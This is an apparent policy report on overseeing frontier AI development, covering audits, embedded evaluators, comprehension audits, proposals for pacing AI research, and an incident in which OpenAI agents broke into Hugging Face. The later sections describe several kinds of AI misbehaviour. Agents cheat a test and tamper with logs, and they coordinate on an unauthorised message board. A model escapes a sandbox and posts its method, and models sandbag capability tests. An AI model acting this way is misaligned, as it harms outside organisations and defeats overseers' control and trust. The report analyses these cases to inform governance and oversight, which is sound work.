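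An accurate audit of one product can still give a misleading picture of the company. A public chatbot might have excellent safeguards while an internal research model has far more permissions and far fewer safeguards. An audit can also become outdated quickly, for example if the company gives an agent a new tool a week after auditors approve it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, and each conclusion to expire automatically when the assumptions behind it stop being true. Models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, so auditors also need records of how models act in ordinary work.

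Companies reasonably worry that auditors will leak their secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates* page. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive. Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks by working on company premises, using monitored laptops and dividing the work so that few people see everything. Merging companies use similar arrangements to examine each other's books. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

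Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them. Possible remedies include waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, rules against shopping for a lenient auditor, and a public body to audit the auditors. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of their AI for free. But it still depends on their permission to publish non-public evidence. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, it wrote private reports for the four companies, which could then approve what non-public evidence it used in public, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted, except where the report noted otherwise. It could not say the same of its later assessment of Anthropic. Regulators could require every audit to include a statement about whether anything important was redacted, since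 this reveals no company secrets and helps readers judge how much to trust the rest.

A shortage of experts may be the tightest limit on outside scrutiny. A statement reproduced in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money is probably not the only problem. Few people know how to assess a frontier company's research, and the companies can usually pay them more than evaluators can. Evaluators have also started to rely on AI. When METR's Kwa estimated how much AI had raised researchers' output at Anthropic, Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

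### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The company and the evaluator first agree on what the evaluator may see and publish. The evaluator then gets accounts on the company's systems, follows the work as it happens, talks to staff and runs tests. An embedded evaluator can come across problems that nobody wrote down, which an ordinary auditor could miss because they have to know which documents to ask for.

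A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities. In effect, these exercises test whether a company's monitoring would catch sabotage, one of the 14 indicators.

METR's longer assessment of Anthropic, from August to October, gave a better picture of research automation than the company's published figures did. According to Globaia, METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Readers who knew only that AI "led" 26% of the work might easily have assumed that it could.

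OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to require such access. Until governments do, a company can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement if it dislikes what they find.

### Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors

Other industries have had resident inspectors for decades, and AI regulators could copy the whole arrangement used at US nuclear plants. US rules require the plants to give resident inspectors the same access as regular employees, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs the inspectors and moves them to a new site after at most seven years. It recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry, so plant operators pay for inspections without choosing the inspectors.

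Evaluators at an AI company could not apply the kind of standard that nuclear inspectors use. A nuclear inspector compares a plant with a licence that specifies its design and operating limits, and the design rarely changes. An evaluator at an AI company might watch an agent launch a training run and have no agreed rule for deciding whether it should have been able to. Even with clear rules, on-site inspectors can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had resident inspectors, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid.

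Banks are more like AI companies, because their risks can change within a day and much of the evidence is confidential. US supervisors have dedicated teams for the largest banks and keep most of their findings secret, which shows that a regulator can see valuable commercial information without publishing it. But bank supervisors also have the capital ratio, which compares a bank's own funds with its risky assets and triggers restrictions if it falls too low. AI regulators have no equivalent, and none of the 14 indicators is reliable enough yet to serve as one.

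Bank supervision can also fail when supervisors find problems but do not act on them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Someone therefore needs the power to limit an AI company's activities when an embedded evaluator finds a serious problem. At present, an evaluator such as METR can do no more than publish the findings that its agreement with the company allows.

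### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement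 on safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, but an evaluator cannot do much if employees think they might be fired for answering honestly. Access agreements could reduce the conflict by specifying which staff may speak to evaluators and what they may share. The law could protect anyone who follows the agreement and give staff a separate, confidential way to reach the regulator.

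### Comprehension audits

All of these methods could confirm that a person approved a change without establishing that the person understood it. In a statement that Bodkin and colleagues quote, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research have to explain it to independent experts. The procedure has six stages:

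1. Auditors with the skills of a technical specialist learn how the company's systems and research process work.
2. They follow code changes, experiments and upcoming approvals, and look for signs that people are reviewing less.
3. They choose pieces of work to audit, such as a change to the way a model is trained. They pick some at random and others because something looks wrong.
4. At short notice, the people responsible answer questions for up to about 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
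5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. The team can appeal, but any restrictions stay in force in the meantime.
6. A review board looks for patterns across audits and checks that different auditors apply the same standard.

The standard for passing is qualitative. For every question about the work's design, code and process, at least one team member must be able to give an adequate answer. Someone must also show reasonable familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. One critical gap is enough to fail. A team can pass after taking a shortcut if it understands the shortcut and its consequences.

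No team has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands. Without this exception, every team would fail, because nobody fully understands how a large model works internally. But the exception would also lower the standard for this part of the work if the industry's understanding declined.

If a team fails, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release systems and could force the company to withdraw earlier releases.

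Auditors would not need to examine everything. If a share p of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits would find at least one failure 99% of the time. With a failure rate of 5%, the same 17 audits would find one only 58% of the time, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. The method is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but it could easily miss a single dangerous change that was badly understood, so the auditors also choose some work because of warning signs.

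Bodkin and colleagues looked for such signs in public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, AI-assisted changes received 36% as many human review comments per line as changes had in early 2024, before coding agents were common. Other changes received 46% as many. Reviewers may not be putting in less effort. The typical regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code, so the same number of comments would have produced a similar drop. But each line still got less attention. The pattern may also be different in frontier companies' private code.

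Staff might try to cram before an audit, so they would get little notice and auditors would ask follow-up questions. Staff might also be blamed for systems that nobody could reasonably be expected to understand, so the proposal would bar companies from punishing individuals over the results, and auditors would judge the team's knowledge as a whole. A harder objection is that people can understand a system and still be wrong about whether it is safe. Auditors would not fail a team for bad scientific judgement, so the audits could only supplement tests of the system itself.

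The audits could also slow research down a great deal. If AI began to produce useful results that no human could follow, audited companies would have to leave them unused or spend time learning to understand them, while competitors without audits could use them immediately. Bodkin and colleagues accept this slowdown until someone can make a strong safety case (a structured argument with evidence) for automating research without human oversight. People who think AI reviewers will soon be more reliable than human ones would say the audits slow research too much for the little safety they add.

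No company has tried comprehension audits. The proposed pilot would have two outside auditors carry out at least 22 audits over about three months, with no power to stop work. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting onboarding and arranging access. One test would be whether two auditors who graded the same team separately agreed at least 90% of the time. The pilot could show whether the audits were practical and consistent, but if the auditors found few gaps, they would not know whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy.

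## Can the law limit how fast AI is used to build better AI?

No law yet limits how quickly a company may use AI to improve AI. The EU, California and New York require companies to assess and report risks, but a company that does so can go as fast as its chips and staff allow. In the second half of 2026, AI company employees, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, several research groups and a California senator all called for limits on speed, which they usually called "pacing".

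The term spread in July with the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The letter did not specify the tools.

### What a limit can act on

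The table lists the main instruments.

| Instrument | What it limits | How a company could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| **Research compute cap** | Compute spent on improving capabilities | Label research as something else |
| **Progressive tax on research compute** | The same compute, by making it more expensive | Pay the tax |
| **Waiting period** | How soon a new model may help to improve later ones | Make many improvements that are each too small to count |
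| **Capability ceiling** | How capable a model may be if researchers use it for AI research | Train the model to do badly on the test |
| **Approval by safety case** | Training or use of a model whose developer cannot show that it is safe enough | Put pressure on the assessors |
| **Pause in large training runs** | New models that need a big run | Keep improving algorithms and existing models |

A cap on research compute reduces how many experiments a company can run. Suppose experiments account for two thirds of the contribution to research, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, and a cap cuts the compute for them to an eighth. With the same researchers, progress would slow to roughly (1/8)^(2/3), or a quarter, of its earlier pace. AI systems doing research also run on the company's chips, so if they did all the work, a cap that covered them as well could slow progress to about an eighth. A cap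 on experiments alone would achieve little if more thought could easily replace experiments, and nobody knows how far it can.

A cap on research compute can be a share of the company's total compute or a fixed amount. Under a 10% cap, a company that doubled its stock of chips could double its research compute. A fixed cap would not grow with the company's stock of chips, but officials would have to revise it as algorithms improved, just as they have to revise compute thresholds.

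A progressive tax raises the price of research compute in steps as a company spends more. For example, a government could charge nothing on the first $1 billion a company spends on research compute in a year, 50% on the second billion and 200% on anything above that. A company that spent $3 billion would owe $2.5 billion. It could decide for itself which experiments were still worth the money. But a company with enough investors could pay the tax instead of cutting back, so a tax suits harms that grow gradually, such as job losses, better than a sudden loss of control over a model. A government could combine the tax with a hard cap at a higher level, and add a limit on individual training runs in case a company hid some of its research.

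Waiting periods and capability ceilings limit the tools used for research rather than the amount of research. Under either rule, a company could devote all its chips to research, but its staff and AI agents would have to use older or weaker models.

Companies have already paused training, but only briefly and voluntarily. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, distinguishes a pause that stops only frontier training runs from one that also stops small-scale research on capabilities. If the small experiments continue, the company will have better algorithms when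 the large runs resume, and it may quickly make up much of the lost time.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US federal law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
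2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially.
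5. The government could block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei wants the waiting period to distinguish ordinary uses of AI, such as writing code to filter training data, from full recursive self-improvement. It would not forbid automated research. If the rule worked, people would have two or three months to examine each new model before it could influence its successor.

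The essay goes further than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

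### What Anthropic has done voluntarily

Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to improve future models' capabilities. Under this wording, staff can still use the model for safety research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer.

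Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the models' alignment and better protect their weights. No safety or security incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it has not made satisfactory progress by January. More than 100 employees are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work. Constantin notes that a few weeks before these announcements, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

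Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause protects the public from misuse but does not slow the feedback loop. Anthropic's researchers can still start using a new model before the public does, unless it is released within 14 days.

### The California bill

California may vote on legal limits before Congress does. In early December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to slow advances in AI and manage the risks better. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (7 December 2026) gives the most detailed account.

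The bill would limit the share of compute a company could devote to recursive self-improvement and require companies to wait before using new models internally to train others. It would also require them to publish each month how much compute went to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The California Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them.

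Quarterly adjustment would be unusually fast for a regulator. California, for example, will review SB 53's definition of a frontier model only once a year. Monthly reports would give the emergency office about three new sets of figures before each decision. The office would also need staff to interpret them, and Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided.

The bill's effect would depend heavily on how it defined recursive self-improvement. If the term meant only AI that builds its successor without people, the cap would cover almost no current work. If it meant any research that AI assists, the cap would cover nearly everything frontier companies do to improve their models.

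The bill has some political support. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to move quickly on legislation.

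### Limits that wait for a trigger

IFP recommends preparing limits now and applying them only if specific dangers appear. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster under this plan than it does today. IFP's example of a pace worth preventing is a daily jump in capability as large as Mythos.

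This approach could appeal to people who disagree about how much AI will accelerate, because those who expect little acceleration would expect the limits never to apply. IFP adds that policies adopted now should be useful even if the danger never materialises. Its 23 preparatory measures include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Knowing when to act is difficult. According to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarks showed its models improving faster, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. A government that waited for the two to agree could lose many months.

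The AI Futures Project would begin sooner. Its members agreed in August that governments should limit the pace aggressively once AI could fully automate software engineering, and should try out moderate limits immediately. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies could use their compute only to run models for external customers. This would stop frontier training, but companies could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.
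2. **Minimum compute allocations.** Companies would have to use perhaps 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities.
3. **Older models for research.** Researchers could use only AI that had finished training at least nine months earlier, or AI below a set capability score.
4. **A maximum risk.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit.

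The group suggests starting with the pause, which needs the least preparation, then choosing either compute allocations or the nine-month rule on older models, and building up to risk limits over time. Under the nine-month rule, the public could often use a model before the company's own researchers could, reversing the present order. Society would then learn what the model can do before the company used it to build something more capable. The rule would also delay when a capable but misaligned model could sabotage research or influence its successor's goals.

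### How much time would a wait buy?

A waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about the length of the wait, and later milestones by around twice that, according to estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The delay can exceed the wait because the rule applies again to each new model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates for two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

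| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

In the model, the six-week delay in Anthropic's pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic keeps doing research during those weeks and can use the results when the training run begins. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. The delay could still be worthwhile, since it is meant to improve security and alignment, and six more weeks of that work may help a lot. Amodei is right that six weeks could hurt a company whose competitors are only a few months behind.

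Lifland's estimates for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day figures likewise depend on the wait staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress. All of Lifland's numbers are medians of wide distributions, so the actual delays could be much longer or shorter.

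The mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. If each generation were delayed by 14 days, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers even this optimistic, because there may be fewer than six generations left before that point.

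The two methods differ mainly in what they assume happens during the wait. Häggström's sum treats all progress as stopping for 14 days. In the AI Futures Project's model, research continues with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. If a new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days costs

W × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress. For example, if each new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, a 14-day wait costs about 2.3 days, and six of them cost 14 days. If each makes research twice as fast, six waits cost 42 days. The total approaches Häggström's 84 days only if the old model is almost useless compared with the new one. The methods also measure delays to different events, so their totals are not directly comparable.

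The same reasoning shows why a wait matters more once AI does most of the research. Take the steady case from the earlier discussion of returns to research effort, in which software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the AI workforce doubles the rate of progress. If researchers can use only models that are at least L months old, the new doubling time T satisfies

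T = 4.5 × 2^(L/T)

A 14-day wait lengthens the doubling time to about 4.8 months, a 60-day wait to 5.7 and a 90-day wait to 6.2. A nine-month wait lengthens it to nine months, because the AI doing the research is then always half as efficient as the best AI available. These figures overstate the effect on today's companies, where people still do much of the work.

A wait also slows rapid progress more than gradual progress, because a 60-day-old model falls further behind when models are improving quickly. Amodei makes this point with a comparison, quoted by Gould and Bostock, to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. People who doubt AI will accelerate much also have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to change little.

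Even so, the estimated delays are well short of Amodei's own goal. In September, he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. If the delay grew in proportion, a full year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The true figure is probably higher, because each day of waiting adds less delay in the 60-day estimate than in the 14-day one. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule is closer to the wait needed for the delay Amodei describes.

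### Compute caps or safety cases?

Under Amodei's plan, the government would sometimes decide whether a particular model was safe enough to train or use. The AI Futures Project now prefers to limit research compute directly, though in August it considered a well-run system of safety cases the best option.

Its main reason was that capping research compute at a constant share would slow progress mostly while AI is still relatively weak. The group thinks extra time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. A safety case can also require a more specific response than slowing down. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, for example, an assessor could insist that the company withdraw the model and fix the problem before continuing. Companies would also have a reason to adopt safer but less efficient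 training methods, because doing so would lower their assessed risk.

But somebody has to estimate that risk. The August plan gives an example in which each of three companies may run about a 1% risk of an irreversible AI takeover per month. Over 18 months, the combined risk would be

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

The plan itself describes such a limit as enormously high. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. Aviation engineers can estimate such numbers from many flights and past failures, while AI assessors would have to predict an event that has never happened, in systems that change every few weeks. METR's report on four frontier companies gave no number for the risk, so regulators could not have used it to enforce such a limit.

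The August plan also warned that companies would put pressure on assessors, and that a bad system of safety cases could crowd out rules that are harder to game. By December the group had changed its position and published a post titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Lifland still supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, despite "many huge problems", because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks themselves. Lifland also thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment.

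The change makes sense if automation is close, because safety cases need competent assessors and agreed methods, which take time to develop. In its November forecast, the group expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers as early as 2027. A government could begin with caps and introduce safety cases as assessors improve, but a company might then have to persuade officials to relax a cap that its competitors want to keep.

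Waiting periods, which the AI Futures Project calls "deployment lags", avoid some of the problems with both approaches. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* compares them with caps. According to the AI Futures Project's August plan, a nine-month lag would allow faster progress than compute allocations while AI was less capable and slower progress later, which is closer to what the group wants. A lag also wouldn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The California bill would combine a waiting period with a cap, so a company that found a way around one would still face the other.

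### Telling research from other work

A research compute cap is useful only if regulators can tell what counts as research. The same chip might be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. A single experiment can also have two purposes. A better method for detecting when a model is confused, for instance, could make the model safer and help the company train a more capable one.

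The AI Futures Project would avoid part of this problem by setting a minimum for customer use, which is easier to recognise than research. Auditors with extensive access would check that the customers were real. Companies could still cheat by hiring an outside firm to generate training data with their models and buying the data back. To prevent this, the plan would bar them from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use.

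For safety research, the plan would require companies to publish the results and, with a few exceptions, the code from any work that counted towards the safety minimum. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would then pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of published research, making it less relevant to their real models. The group suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, adjusting the rules on publication, and then raising the minimum to perhaps 25%. It assumes that even then, the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective allocation to capabilities would be about 10% rather than the official 5%.

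A waiting period requires a different check, because auditors would have to decide whether each use of a new model contributed to AI research. Launching a training run clearly does. Summarising papers for a researcher is a less clear case, as is fixing a fault in software that both researchers and customers use. Auditors could examine samples of the model's activity and use AI to sort the rest. A complete ban on internal use during the wait would be simpler to enforce, but it would stop staff from testing the model and using it to look for security flaws.

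### What counts as a new model?

Companies could also exploit the definition of a new model. Amodei's waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its model by 2% every week, as in the earlier example, could argue that no version was significantly better than the last, so its researchers would never have to wait.

Regulators could instead measure improvement from the last version that completed a waiting period. With a 10% limit, the company would reach it in the fifth week, however small each step was. Under the AI Futures Project's stricter wording, researchers may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, so any further training restarts the wait. But a company could not then quickly correct dangerous behavior in its research model. The rule would therefore need an exception for safety fixes, and companies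 might try to pass off improvements as fixes.

Neither version would cover every change. A company could improve an old model without changing its parameters, by giving it better tools, more time to reason or more copies to work with. A capability ceiling could cover these changes if evaluators tested the whole system, but a company would have a reason to make its AI perform badly on the tests. The August plan suggests briefly training the model on AI research tasks to reveal hidden ability, and having automated auditors look for signs that the company had trained it to underperform. Evaluators could also keep some tests private.

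### The cost of going slower

Slower AI research could delay medical treatments and other benefits. Amodei, who supports a slowdown, described in September how his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a disease killed 600,000 people a year, and a two-month delay in AI research delayed its cure by two months, about 100,000 more people would die. The delay to a cure would often be shorter, because laboratory work, clinical trials and manufacturing also take time.

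IFP replies that limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, since companies could use the freed compute to apply existing models to medicine or to reach more customers. Requiring a minimum allocation of compute for customers would encourage this. But existing models may not be able to do what future ones could, so some benefits would still come later. IFP also argues that a carefully prepared limit could prevent a harsher one. If a serious accident happened first, frightened politicians might ban new data centres altogether, blocking useful applications along with dangerous research.

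Häggström, by contrast, objects that the proposals accept far too much danger. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do, so 14 days is no substitute for stopping. Lifland also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while the US seeks an international agreement. Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

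### Capture and favouritism

David Sacks, who also opposes the compute threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The accusation is that a leading company wants rules that it can afford but smaller competitors cannot. Audits and risk assessments do cost a small company proportionally more. This is one reason to apply them only to frontier developers, and the California bill would cover just five.

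Some limits would protect established companies more than other limits would. Under a rule that 70% of compute must serve customers, a new laboratory with few customers would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out, while a company with a popular chatbot might already comply. A fixed cap on research compute would have the opposite effect, because a small company could stay below it without changing anything. Waiting periods would also do little to protect a leading company, because they would restrict how quickly it could use a better model to build an even better one, which is the advantage it would most want to keep.

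Anthropic's motives therefore matter less than the details of the law. Its October draft gave critics more reason for suspicion because it would have overridden some state laws while making it hard for the government to block a model. The November plan would leave states free to go further in most areas and preserve companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026) supports both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that careful management by companies is enough to make superintelligence safe.

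A government could also misuse the rules to slow every company except one it favours. The AI Futures Project considers safety cases particularly vulnerable to this, because an official could reject one company's case and accept another's without anyone being able to prove bias. Caps that apply equally to all frontier companies are harder to abuse. An official could still ignore cheating by a favoured company, but the compute records would provide clearer evidence of it. Amodei's plan would require a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking models, to avoid secret or arbitrary decisions.

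The US government has already acted against a single developer. In June 2026, it used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the public market. Legislators could reduce the risk of favouritism by requiring any change to a cap or waiting period to apply to every covered company on the same date, with published reasons. That safeguard would not work for a decision to block one model, so companies would also need a quick way to appeal to a court.

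## What rules would keep a person answerable for an agent that runs unattended?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to. About 1,200 agents, most of them supposed to be working alone on a test of hacking skill, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The incident is unusually well documented, so it is a good test of the rules that governments and companies have proposed for unattended agents.

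### What happened at Hugging Face

The agents were trying to cheat on the test by searching other companies' systems for solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject it, so many kept going for days. The break-in did not improve their scores.

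The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets and one database among what they reached, but adds that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped. The agents also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

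| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who later handle the July outage do not know about the board. |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage. Security staff rebuild the affected system, and testing resumes. |
| 8–13 July | The agents regain internet access and break into Hugging Face. |
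| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion. |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in the company's own systems. Staff start stopping the tests. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the two intrusions, notifies Hugging Face and discloses its involvement to the public. |

OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It now requires them whenever a model at least this capable uses tools in training or testing. It has also isolated its test environments more strictly and clarified who can stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, its staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

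OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company had improved them using what it learned from this incident, so this is only weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of incident.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices, on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the results, wrote that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their answers and tried to tamper with logs.

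### The California lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI accepts that it tested the models with reduced safeguards, did not monitor the tests properly and missed early warnings. The dispute is mainly about what the company knew and what it had promised. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI had misled the public by promising robust monitoring, and that it obstructed the state's investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit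 singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's August report credits the company's own alert on 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) may reconcile the two. OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had hacked an outsider, and could not connect that intrusion to the one in its own systems, until Hugging Face disclosed it. In every version, OpenAI failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

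OpenAI has told state investigators about 80 cases in which it lost control of its models and they accessed other organisations' networks or websites, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's public disclosure page listed only 19 incidents by mid-October, though the two counts may use different definitions. Most of the 19 dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or disclose them.

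The financial penalties could be small. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

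Other companies have had similar problems. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes an early version that a researcher had asked to escape from an isolated environment. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. Anthropic later paused some training after two further incidents.

### Rules for a task that lasts several days

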